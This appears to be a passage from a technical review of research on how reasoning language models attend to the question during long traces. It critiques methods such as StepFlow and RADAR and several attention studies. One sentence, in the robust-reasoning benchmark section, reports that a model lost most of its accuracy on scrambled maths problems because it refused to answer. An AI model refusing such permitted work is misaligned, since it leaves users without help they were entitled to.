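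| R1-Distill-7B | 54.0 → 62.5 | 39.2 → 43.8 | 49.1 → 57.6 | 37.6 → 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 69.7 → 72.1 | 50.2 → 57.7 | 59.1 → 63.1 | 53.1 → 59.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 72.6 → 74.5 | 54.9 → 66.7 | 62.1 → 64.5 | 57.2 → 63.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 41.8 → 47.9 | 39.1 → 46.5 | 57.1 → 64.0 | 52.4 → 62.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 63.4 → 66.0 | 62.0 → 69.2 | 65.2 → 70.3 | 70.0 → 79.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 → 57.3 | 40.0 → 48.0 | 58.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 50.3 |

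Accuracy rose in every case, including on the two easier mathematics sets left out here. StepFlow also beat five other methods, such as a prompt to plan first, in 35 of 36 comparisons. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS at medium effort gained 3.4 points on easy problems and about 14 on medium and hard ones, which fits the idea that long chains benefit most. The largest gain in the table, 11.8 points for R1-Distill-32B on AIME 2025, is hard to reconcile with the same model's gain of 1.9 points on AIME 2024, a similar contest.

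Each repair also helps by itself. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort:

| Repair | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Attention shift only | 64.5% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Carried residue only | 64.0% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Both | 69.2% | 70.3% | 79.5% |

On AIME 2025, the separate gains of 2.5 and 2.0 points add up to less than the joint gain of 7.2 points. Both separate results fall within the paper's 95% interval for the unmodified model, 58% to 66%. Even that interval looks too narrow, because its width is about right for 480 answers to different problems. The model actually answered 30 problems 16 times each, and answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

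StepFlow takes about 1.35 times as much computation as ordinary generation. It raised R1-Distill-32B's average accuracy on the two AIME sets from 63.8% to 70.6%. Using the extra computation for longer traces instead gave 65.0%, and a majority vote among eight separate answers gave 70.2% with eight times the computation.

The 66.5% reported in this comparison for a vote between two answers is puzzling. When two answers disagree, neither has a majority, and picking one at random gives the same expected accuracy as a single answer. The paper doesn't say how ties were broken.

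### Doubts about the baselines

Xu and colleagues say that they ran the unmodified models with the same settings and random seeds as StepFlow. They appear not to have done this for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 models, whose baseline scores on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond are identical, to the decimal, to those in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

The headline baseline of 54.9% has a related problem, because the stated procedure can't produce it. With 480 answers, 263 correct ones give 54.8% and 264 give 55.0%. The procedure can produce 66.7%, from 320 correct answers, but not StepFlow's 74.5% on AIME 2024. If the baseline comes from another team's run, differences in set-up may explain part of the gain.

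Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, measured 56.6% for the same unmodified model on AIME 2025, averaged over 64 runs. Just switching between versions of the AIME problem files moved scores by up to 3.9 points. Against the 56.6% baseline, StepFlow's gain would still be a substantial 10.1 points.

The discrepancy is worse for GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI's model card lists 72.1% on AIME 2025 and 80.0% on AIME 2024 at medium effort without tools. With StepFlow, the model reached 69.2% and 66.0%, below OpenAI's scores for the unmodified model. At low effort, the two sources agree to within about 2 points. Something in Xu and colleagues' set-up probably lowered the model's scores at medium effort, and StepFlow may have recovered part of that loss. The ablation above starts from this weak baseline.

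### The 60 problems

To find out which errors StepFlow corrects, Xu and colleagues sorted them by hand:

| Type of error | R1-Distill-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Losing an intermediate result | 38% | 30% |
| Forgetting a premise | 34% | 42% |
| Skipping a step | 18% | 14% |
| Wrong concept | 10% | 14% |

The paper doesn't report how many cases StepFlow corrected. The main text describes these cases as "all 60" AIME problems on which the baseline failed and StepFlow succeeded, but the two AIME sets contain only 60 problems, and the models solve many of them without StepFlow. The appendix refers to "all AIME 24/25 problems (60 total)", which suggests that 60 is the size of the two sets. All eight percentages are even, which would fit 50 answers per model, though this is a guess.

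The text's figure of 38% for forgotten premises is the average of 34% and 42%. It covers only the errors that StepFlow corrected, so it doesn't estimate how often long reasoning fails because the model lost part of the question. It also doesn't show that StepFlow corrects these failures at a higher rate than other errors, because the paper doesn't report what share of all the models' errors they make up. If that share were also 38%, the rates would be the same.

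An example from GPQA-Diamond, which asks for the ratio of two planets' temperatures, is also confusing. With StepFlow, the model calculates 0.833 and answers B, which the paper marks as correct, but in the printed options B is 0.75 and C is 0.83. Either the paper misprinted the options or the model's answer doesn't follow from its reasoning.

### Does the repair confirm the diagnosis?

Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the two patterns and the gains suggestive, and say they haven't formally proved it. But they argue that the gains are too specific to come from a general boost, citing the types of error corrected, the different profiles of the two repairs, and the layers where the repairs work best. The profiles hardly differ, however, since the separate gains from the two repairs are within half a point of each other on all three benchmarks in the ablation.

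The evidence on layers is this comparison on AIME 2025, with GPT-OSS at low effort:

| Layers changed | R1-Distill-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| Bottom and top quarters | 66.7% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Bottom and top thirds | 64.0% | 44.0% | 45.2% |
| Bottom and top halves | 62.3% | 42.0% | 43.0% |

Changing fewer layers worked better in all three models, possibly because a smaller disturbance does less harm. But every row includes the outer quarters, so the table can't show whether changing the middle layers alone would have worked as well, or whether the repairs would work if their places were swapped. The middle layers would be an obvious place to test, since Nguyen and colleagues found the heads that read and match rules there.

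The best evidence for specificity comes from a test that the paper presents as a robustness check. Xu and colleagues moved the step boundaries to random positions and measured accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. They write that accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points, but their table shows drops of up to 3.8. GPT-OSS dropped from 70.3% to 66.8%, which is almost exactly what the attention shift achieves by itself. The carried residue therefore seems to help only at the start of a real step, which counts against the idea that any small disturbance in the upper layers would help. Adding a random vector of the same size at the real boundaries would show whether the residue's content matters too.

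Unrelated changes can also raise these scores. One rival method added the sentence "Wait, maybe using Python here is a good idea" to the prompt, although the models could not run code. With this addition, GPT-OSS at medium effort went from 70.0% to 74.5% on LiveCodeBench, the same gain as with the attention shift.

After StepFlow is applied, Step-Saliency shows more influence from the question in the early layers, an increase that the attention shift itself imposes. A stronger test would be to take problems that a model solves reliably, lower the question's share in the early layers to the level found in wrong traces, and see whether the same premises go missing.

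The repairs can also preserve mistakes. In an AIME 2025 problem, the model dropped an absolute value in its third step, and with StepFlow it carried the wrong constraint forward more reliably.

### Other comparisons of correct and wrong traces

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Step-Saliency or StepFlow. Several other studies from 2026 compare what happens inside the model during correct and wrong reasoning, but they measure different things and their results only partly agree.

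The closest support for the late-layer pattern comes from *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), who studied attention from the answer to the trace in the middle-to-late layers of three models. For each answer token, they computed the attention-weighted average position in the trace. In correct solutions, this position usually moves steadily forward as the answer progresses, and attention returns to key steps such as constraints and conclusions, while in wrong solutions attention tends to be scattered.

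Three people classified 200 solutions by R1-Distill-Llama-8B to school-level word problems. Where all three agreed, they found the orderly pattern in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 wrong ones. Chen and colleagues counted only attention to the trace, so they couldn't check whether wrong answers attend more to their own tokens.

They also tried to induce the orderly pattern by adding a steering vector, the average difference in activations between correct solutions with a good reading pattern and wrong solutions with a poor one. Their best method raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.4%. A steering vector built from correct and wrong solutions, ignoring the reading pattern, gave 87.5%, so the pattern accounts for at most 0.9 points.

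*Echoes as Anchors* (2026) found that, in the same model and on the same kind of problem, wrong traces attended significantly more to the original question than correct ones did at 22 of the first 32 answer positions. Correct traces attended more to the model's own restatement of the question. A model can evidently fail even when it attends to the question a lot, and can succeed while reading the conditions from a copy. A direct score such as Step-Saliency would count the copy as part of the trace.

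In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how spread out attention is at layers 3, 14 and 22 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average spread barely differed between right and wrong answers, but it varied more from token to token in wrong answers, most consistently at layers 3 and 22. These locations match Xu and colleagues' early and late patterns, but the result doesn't fit their description of the early one. If wrong answers came from early layers fixed on a few recent tokens, their attention should be more concentrated on average. The test is indirect, since this model isn't trained to write long traces and the measure ignores gradients. Wang and colleagues make no causal claim.

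Studies of the hidden vectors disagree about whether the vectors change more in correct or incorrect reasoning. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how much the vectors change from one token to the next and from one layer to the next. In Qwen3-0.6B, the changes were larger in correct traces, especially near the end of the trace and in the higher layers. The pattern also appeared in larger reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B, but was weak on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), however, found that the vectors of factually wrong steps were more volatile across the middle and late layers. Both could be right, because the first study scores whole traces, mostly in mathematics, and the second scores single steps in medicine. Neither measures what information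 from the question the vectors carry.

Furuya and Tanimura also checked whether trace length explained their result. Length alone predicted correctness well, because wrong traces tend to be longer. Their measure still separated correct from wrong answers among traces of similar length, at least for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) treats length as a built-in confounder in such comparisons and removes its effect statistically. Xu and colleagues compared correct and wrong traces for identical prompts, which holds the question's length constant but not the trace's.

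## How attention to the question changes with length, and whether more is better

A longer trace lowers the question's share of attention even if the model reads the question the same way. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, and 200 of them belong to the question. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the question gets 200/1,200 of the attention, or 16.7%. After 10,000 tokens, it gets 2.0%. Researchers call this attention dilution.

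The head would have to give each question token ten times the weight of a trace token to keep the question's share of attention at 16.7% after 10,000 tokens. This requires a pre-softmax score ln 10 ≈ 2.3 higher. Singling out one token gets harder at a similar rate. If all other tokens have equal scores, a head puts half its attention on the "5" in the pens problem when that token's score is 7.1 higher than the rest in a context of 1,200 tokens, or 9.2 higher in one of 10,200. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a head that matches the right token strongly can still find it even when the trace is long.

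A falling share is therefore no evidence that a model is losing track of the question, unless it falls faster than length alone would predict. The usual correction divides the question's share by the share it would get if attention were even:

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_{j \in Q} a_{tj}}{n_Q / N_t}$$

Here $n_Q$ is the number of question tokens and $N_t$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. A value of 1 means that question tokens get the same attention as the average token. But this correction has a bias of its own, as two invented heads show:

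| Head | Measure | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads attention evenly | Share | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Spreads attention evenly | Relative to even | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always puts 10% on the question | Share | 10% | 10% |
| Always puts 10% on the question | Relative to even | 0.6 | 5.1 |

The second head's corrected score rises more than eightfold even though its behavior stays the same, so the safest comparison is between positions with about the same amount of text before them.

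The fix by Xu and colleagues already adjusts for length, because below its cap, the minimum share of attention for the question is the square root of the share it would get if attention were spread evenly.

### Attention to constraints after reasoning

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow simple instructions, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas, with and without a prompt to reason first. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, all but one of the models satisfied fewer constraints after reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell the most, from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points. On ComplexBench, where the constraints depend on one another, Llama lost only 0.9 points.

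The scoring may account for some of the loss. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned first and then wrote an Italian haiku that met every constraint. The response still failed the ban on commas because the reasoning before the haiku contained commas.

To find out whether the models were neglecting the constraints, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the words that express each one. If $C$ is the set of these tokens and $a_{tj}^{(\ell)}$ is the attention in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, the constraint attention at position $t$ is

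$$\alpha_t^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_{tj}^{(\ell)}$$

They averaged this over the answer tokens and subtracted the average with reasoning from the average without it. The difference was positive in most cases, so the answer tokens usually attended less to the constraints when a reasoning trace came before the answer.

Length alone predicts this drop in constraint attention, because the formula has no baseline that corrects for the number of tokens. If the prompt has 60 tokens and the answer has 200, the model can attend to 160 tokens halfway through a direct answer, and an even spread gives each one 0.63% of the attention. With a 300-token reasoning trace before the answer, there are 460 tokens and each gets 0.22%. Constraint attention falls by 65%, even though the head gives every token equal attention in both cases.

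Comparing prompts where reasoning hurt with prompts where it helped is more informative. The drop was larger where reasoning hurt, especially in the early to middle layers. Both groups have a reasoning trace, so the presence of one can't explain the difference. Trace length is unlikely to explain it either, because Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on the score. For the two models whose layers they examined, the correlation coefficients were between −0.004 and 0.09.

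The lengths of the prompt and the direct answer could still explain the gap. Attention per token is highest in a short context, so it can fall the most when a trace is added to a short prompt. If reasoning also does more harm on short prompts, prompt length would produce the gap. The layer results come only from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which are much smaller than the models people use for reasoning. Nobody tested whether raising attention to a neglected constraint makes the model obey it.

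### Several problems in one context

Dilution should do the most harm when a model has already written a lot of text unrelated to the current problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) creates this situation by putting several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt, asking the model to solve them in order, and scoring only the last. When the model starts on that problem, its reasoning traces for all the others lie between the question and its solution.

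All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, solved the last problem less often as the number of problems before it grew. The commercial models' accuracy fell less, though the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four.

For some of the open models, they also measured where attention went while the model solved the fourth and final problem. They divided the context into the system prompt and general instructions, the three earlier problems with their traces, and the final problem with its own trace. For each token the model generated in that last trace, they summed the attention weights in each region, then averaged over tokens and heads. The first few layers attended mostly to the final problem. In the middle and late layers, the earlier problems still received 10% to 16.5% of the attention. The system prompt received up to 32.9%, mostly because it contains the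 attention sink.

Golikov and colleagues describe this as attention leaking into irrelevant text, and argue that it pollutes later reasoning. But the earlier problems get much less attention than an even spread would give them. If all four traces are equally long, the three earlier ones make up all of the reasoning so far when the model starts the last problem and three quarters of it when the model finishes, so an even spread would give them 86% on average. They get 10% to 16.5%, less than a fifth of that. Part of the difference probably comes from heads that favour nearby text whatever it contains, but the model is clearly not treating the old problems like the current one.

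Even a little attention to the earlier traces can do harm, but it is only one possible explanation for the fall in accuracy. A model given four problems may also put less effort into each, or reach its 128,000-token limit, which counts as a failure. Blocking attention from the last solution to the earlier traces would separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the cause would be interference from those traces.

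The measurement also gives little information about attention to the question itself, because it counts the final question and the reasoning about it as one region. A model that attended only to its latest reasoning steps, and not to the question, could get the same score.

The rest of the benchmark tests whether models can recover a question from scrambled text. It applies 13 reversible changes to AIME problems, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid, and tells the model how to undo them. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Many of these changes break words into single characters, so the open models may fail when they encode the question, before dilution can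 have any effect.

### Deleting the image or the question partway through

A more direct test is to remove the question partway through the reasoning and see how much accuracy falls. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with questions that include an image, such as a geometry diagram. They stopped the model midway through its reasoning, removed the image and let it finish. On a hard subset of MathVista, a collection of visual mathematics problems, accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

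According to Sun and colleagues, a model's attention to the image declines as its reasoning grows longer, and the model comes to rely too much on its own text. They call this visual forgetting, and they report better results when they bring the image back at later stages.

The small drop doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, though. A model that has written down every length and angle it needs can finish without the diagram, just as it can finish the pens problem without the question once its trace contains "12 − 5". The drop would also be small if the model had never used the image. Running the model without the image from the start would show how many questions it can answer from the text alone, and removing the image much earlier in the run would show when it copies the details it needs.

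A similar experiment exists for text. In *The First Impression Problem* (2026), Dang, Li and colleagues let R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reason until it first reached an answer, then deleted the question from the prompt and let the model continue. CharCount asks how often a letter occurs in a word, and KnowLogic contains logic problems with four options, of which several may be right:

| Test | Accuracy, question kept | Accuracy, question deleted | First answer at token | Length, question kept | Length, question deleted |
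|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount, English | 93.8% | 93.2% | 259 | 541 | 453 |
| CharCount, Chinese | 73.4% | 72.9% | 245 | 1,082 | 783 |
| KnowLogic | 27.2% | 29.3% | 4,922 | 6,321 | 5,858 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 5,023 | 10,796 | 7,706 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 4,323 | 13,429 | 10,303 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the simple tasks and rose on the harder ones. The AIME gains were one problem in 2024 and three in 2025, so they could easily be chance. Still, the results show no sign that the model needed the question after its first answer, which came a little before the halfway point on AIME 2024. KnowLogic is a good test of this because the model got most of those problems wrong, and keeping the question didn't help it correct those errors.

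Deleting the question removes only the original wording. The traces that Dang and colleagues print begin by restating the problem, and the model can still read that copy, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that the conditions no longer matter. The result fits well with the opposite experiment by He and colleagues, in which other open models did far worse when they kept the question but lost the finished trace. Once a trace is well advanced, it seems to contain most of what the model needs, including the parts of the question copied into it.

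### Overthinking and attention to the question

Deleting the question also made the model write 31% to 53% less after the first answer. Dang and colleagues conclude that too much attention to the question causes overthinking, in which a model keeps checking an answer it has already found.

They attribute this to a first impression, meaning the answer the model favours before it reasons. If the reasoning arrives at a different answer, the model keeps expressing doubt about the result. To measure the first impression, they made each model answer without reasoning 64 times. They then split the questions into halves by how far these answers lay from the reasoned one. Across three models and five sets of questions, the traces were 15% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap.

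Hard questions would produce the same pattern, because they lead to both bad guesses and long reasoning. Dang and colleagues found that the number of tokens before the first answer was similar whatever the size of the gap, so the extra length came mostly from later checking.

Their strongest evidence comes from changing the first impression by training. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on statements about particular CharCount questions, such as how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". Models trained on statements about other questions served as the control:

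| Training statements | Average length, control | Average length, trained | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, for questions with good first impressions | 356 tokens | 455 tokens | 89.5% | 83.4% |
| Correct, for questions with bad first impressions | 601 tokens | 412 tokens | 67.0% | 76.6% |

A wrong first impression evidently makes the reasoning longer, at least when counting letters. The role of attention is much less certain.

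Dang and colleagues measured attention as a ratio to what a token would receive if attention were spread evenly, leaving out the first three tokens because they act as attention sinks. On CharCount in Chinese, question tokens scored more than four times as high in steps where the model reconsiders its answer, which often begin with "Wait", as in other steps. This held only in layers 21 to 30 of 48 (a relative depth of 0.44 to 0.63). A caption in the paper describes the trend as the same in the other layers, but the appendix reports no marked rise in them.

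Position in the trace could inflate such a comparison, since a head with a constant share of attention on the question gets a higher ratio later on. A further analysis reduces this risk by comparing the first five points of reconsideration with random points between them. Attention to the question still rises at the points of reconsideration, but the rise gets smaller as the reasoning continues. An even-spread baseline doesn't explain this decline, though the evidence comes from one simple task with short traces. Dang and colleagues think the decline helps, because it lets the model settle on the result of its reasoning.

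But to check how "strawberry" is spelled, a model has to attend to the word, which is in the question. High attention to the question may simply be part of checking, whatever prompted the check. Deleting the question can't tell us whether this is so, because it removes the text as well as the attention, which leaves the model less to check against. A cleaner test would be to lower attention to the question in layers 21 to 30, only at the points where the model might write "Wait".

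The first impression also fades quickly by one measure. In 100 cases where the model's direct answer was usually 2 and the right answer was 3, the researchers made it answer after each sentence of its reasoning. On average, its preference for 2 was no longer visible after one sentence, in which it spelled out the word. In a subset with stronger first impressions, the preference faded more gradually. A probe could still predict the direct answer 72% of the time from the vectors at points where the model reconsidered, but that doesn't show that the model was using that information.

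Dang and colleagues also tried stopping the reasoning whenever attention to the question at the end of a sentence was unusually high. On CharCount in Chinese, this cut the average length from 1,082 to 494 tokens, and accuracy fell by only half a point. High attention is therefore a usable signal for when to stop on this task. The model typically reaches its first answer after about 245 tokens, so a comparison with stopping at random points after that answer would show how much of the saving depends on the attention signal.

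These findings don't necessarily contradict the gains from StepFlow, which forces more attention onto the question. StepFlow acts in the bottom quarter of the layers and throughout the trace, while the extra attention in overthinking appears in the middle layers after the model has an answer. A model could need more information from the question when working out a step than when deciding whether to stop.

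### Failed answers that attend more to constraints

More attention to part of the question can also accompany wrong answers. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and added constraints that its own solution already met. For example, if the solution had 18 sentences, the new prompt could ask for at least 18. The model could have repeated its old answer, but it often got the problem wrong. With five such constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems it had solved before, averaged over mathematics, code and questions that require several facts. Qwen3-32B solved 81.1%.

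When researchers select problems a model has solved and then change the prompt, the model will inevitably fail some of them, because a few of its successes were lucky. As a control, Qi and colleagues paraphrased mathematics problems to the same length without adding constraints, and six open models kept 92.6% to 97.9% of their successes. Adding constraints lowered this by a further 2.9 to 8.0 percentage points, which is a fairer estimate of how much constraints hurt performance in mathematics.

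To measure attention, they took the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of a head's attention. If $T$ is this set, $C$ the constraint tokens and $N_t$ the length of the context, the score is

$$c_t = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T|} \Bigg/ \frac{|C|}{N_t}$$

Suppose the context has 500 tokens, 50 of which belong to the constraints. If the ten most attended tokens together receive half the attention, and two of them are constraint tokens, the score is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. Constraint tokens are then twice as common among the most attended tokens as in the whole context.

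The score, averaged over the last four layers of seven models, was higher in failed solutions than in successful ones at most points in the output, and the gap widened towards the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that excessive attention to the constraints interferes with the reasoning.

The gap may widen partly because of length. If the context in the example grows to 1,000 tokens and the head still has two constraint tokens among its top ten, the score doubles to 4. Failed solutions that run longer would therefore score higher near the end even if the heads' attention to the constraints did not change. Length affects the score less earlier in the output, where the gap was already present but smaller.

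The direction of causation is also unclear. A model may attend more to a length or format requirement because it has trouble meeting that requirement. In some of the failures, mostly in models that write out their reasoning, the solution was right and only the format or completeness of the output was wrong.

One error by Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had little to do with reading the question. The problem asks for the total number of crabs that three people have. With four constraints added, the model correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46, but then gave their sum as 86 instead of 122. It had probably left out the 36, which was already in its own trace.

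Attention to the constraints can be high while attention to the rest of the question is low. An attention head's weights sum to one, so any weight on "write at least 18 sentences" is unavailable for "4 fewer crabs than Bo". In the failed solutions, the model may have attended too little to the conditions of the problem and heavily to the rules about style and length.

*When Thinking Fails* counts a broken constraint as a failure and finds that failures go with low attention to constraints. Qi and colleagues count a wrong solution as a failure and find that failures go with high attention to constraints. Both results would follow if the constraints and the rest of the prompt compete for attention, but the measurements come from different layers, and nobody has tested this by shifting attention from one part to the other. Competition would also be compatible with *Echoes as Anchors*, where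 total attention to the question is higher in wrong traces, because the condition that matters could still receive a smaller share.

### Attention in endless reasoning

Models sometimes keep reasoning without ever stopping. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a method meant to detect this from attention. RADAR sorts reasoning into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and endless loops. To get enough examples of the last two, the researchers used inputs designed to keep a model reasoning. A simple classifier identified the right category 89.8% of the time, averaged over five open models. The classifier uses the trend in a measure called prompt attention share, the similarity between the attention given to the same words in the prompt and in the output, and the length of the output so far.

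The prompt attention share should show whether runaway reasoning attends to the question too much or too little, but the paper defines it inconsistently. The text describes it as the prompt's share of attention, while the formula adds up attention to the tokens from the last prompt token onwards, which are almost all the model's own output. The discussion of the results treats a high value as attention to the output in some states and to the prompt in others.

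An appendix figure supports the text's definition. For loops in GLM-4.7-Flash, the length-corrected score reaches 44 after 4,000 tokens. If the score were the output's share divided by the output's proportion of the context, it could reach 44 only with a prompt of more than 170,000 tokens. But the paper corrects for length in two ways, dividing by the output's proportion in one formula and multiplying by the prompt's proportion in the next, so this figure doesn't settle what the curves show. The curves therefore can't be used as evidence that runaway reasoning attends to the question more or less than normal reasoning does.

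When the classifier predicts trouble, RADAR rescales attention in selected layers towards the pattern of normal reasoning. The share of runs that ended in a loop fell from 37.0% to 27.2% on average, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. Attention evidently plays some part in keeping the loops going. But the rescaling both changes the balance of attention between prompt and output and weakens attention to words that the output keeps repeating, and the second change alone might be enough to break a loop.

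## Keeping the question available: restating, caching and clearing context

Late in its reasoning, a model can retrieve a condition from the question or from a copy in its own trace. Anyone who runs a model can influence both sources by repeating the question, choosing which cached vectors to keep and controlling what else is in the context.

### Restating the question in the trace

Many reasoning models begin their trace by restating the question. *Echoes as Anchors* used a trained classifier to detect such openings, and found them in 78% of Qwen3-8B's traces on GSM8K and 86% of a gpt-oss model's. In the pens problem, a trace that opens with "Tom gives away 5, and I need the number left" contains a second copy of the 5. Unlike the original, this copy comes after "How many are left?", so its vectors can reflect what the question asks.

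The researchers then measured how much attention the trace paid to the question and to its own opening in layers 7 to 18 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has 32 layers:

| Attention to | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| The opening of the trace | 14.5% | 11.6% |

They conclude that restating the question refocuses the model's attention on the problem, mainly in the middle layers. But the gap they measured between correct and wrong traces in attention to the opening was nearly the same at all depths, at 0.82 standard deviations in layers 0 to 6 and 0.83 in both layers 7 to 18 and layers 19 to 31.

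A gap of the same size at every depth could come from trace length. The average attention to the opening includes attention from the opening's own tokens, which mostly attend to nearby text. Suppose the tokens in a 220-token opening place 40% of their attention on the opening, and all later tokens place 5% there. The average is then 17.8% in a 600-token trace and 13.6% in a 900-token trace, although the model behaves identically in both. Wrong traces are usually longer, which alone would lower their scores.

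The opening also seems to contain more than a restatement. The researchers estimated where the restatement ends with the classifier, which only detects whether one is present, and got an average of 219 tokens. In their training data, restatements added only about 39 tokens to a trace. Much of the attention to the opening may therefore go to the first steps of the solution.

Deleting a trace's opening lowered the log-probability of the remaining text by 1.14 per token in correct traces and by 1.29 in wrong ones. By this measure, wrong traces depend on their openings slightly more than correct ones do, which differs from the attention-weight result.

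A reminder seems to help, but the evidence for how it helps is weaker. The researchers took traces that had led to wrong answers, cut them in half and let the model continue, either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again". The reminder raised the share of correct answers from 15.9% to 26.2% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21.3% to 29.3% in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no reasoning training, the share stayed at 10.6%. The inserted words contain nothing from the question, so they may work partly by making the model doubt what it has written. A control with a general phrase such as "let me check my work" would show how much of the gain depends on returning to the question.

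*Echoes as Anchors* also proposes two methods. The first fine-tunes a model on correct traces that begin with a restatement. The control models trained on the same traces with the restatement removed (the arrows run from the control to the new method):

| Model | GSM8K | MathQA | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.8% → 94.2% | 47.0% → 58.8% | 1.8% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% → 93.1% | 51.8% → 53.7% | 5.0% → 6.1% |
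| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.5% → 78.2% | 31.4% → 34.8% | 0.8% → 3.0% |

Accuracy rose in eight of nine cases. The exception, R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, disappears under more lenient scoring (79.5% and 79.7%). The gains in the last column may mostly reflect formatting, because scores below 10% suggest that the grading program failed to recognise most of the correct answers. In another experiment in the same paper, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores around 60% to 70% on MATH-500, a sample of the collection used in that column.

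The second method, Echoic Prompting, needs no training. When the model finishes its first chain of reasoning, the method appends a reminder and the full question, and the model continues. On AIME 2024 and MATH-500, R1-Distill-Llama-8B did better with this than with inserted filler words such as "Hmm". The paper shows the gains only as curves. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the model answered each once, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

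These results are a reason to keep the restatement when shortening the traces of reasoning models with about 8 billion parameters. They don't establish that the restatement works by redirecting attention.

### Repeating the prompt

Repeating the question in the prompt is faster than having the model restate it while writing, because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed giving the question twice, so that the tokens of the second copy can attend to all of the first. It reported consistent gains, with some exceptions in an early version of ChatGPT.

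In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the entire prompt for seven widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. The significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

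The causal mask could explain these results. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, where the model would otherwise process the options before seeing the question. When the task was to find the 25th name in a list placed before the question, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the benefit comes from the repeated text, not the extra tokens. Ok and Lee's experiments on the order of passages and options also pointed to the causal mask, which may explain why placing the question after the reasoning helps too.

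When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in five comparisons, hurt in one and made no clear difference in 22. Chance would produce about three significant results in 28, so this is weak evidence of any benefit. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, since a reasoning trace often starts by repeating parts of the prompt anyway.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt performance on three question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage of text. Repeating the whole prompt also repeats the passage, which may explain the different results, though the studies also used different models and tasks.

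Good evidence therefore supports repeating the whole prompt for models that answer directly, at least those from early 2025. This method can be used with commercial models because it requires no access to their internals.

### Repeating a constraint after the reasoning

Unlike a condition such as the 5 in the pens problem, a rule about the form of the answer isn't needed to solve the problem, so the model may never copy it into the trace. By the time the answer begins, the rule may be thousands of tokens away.

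*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. It combines 420 problems with one to three rules each, such as answering in Chinese or using exactly three bullet points. The best of the 23 open models tested, Qwen3-14B, obeyed all the rules in only 50.7% of cases.

Models followed fewer rules when their traces were longer. This could be because hard problems produce long traces, but difficulty can't explain a second result. Fu and colleagues made a 1.5-billion-parameter model keep reasoning on the same problems by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, and compliance fell steadily.

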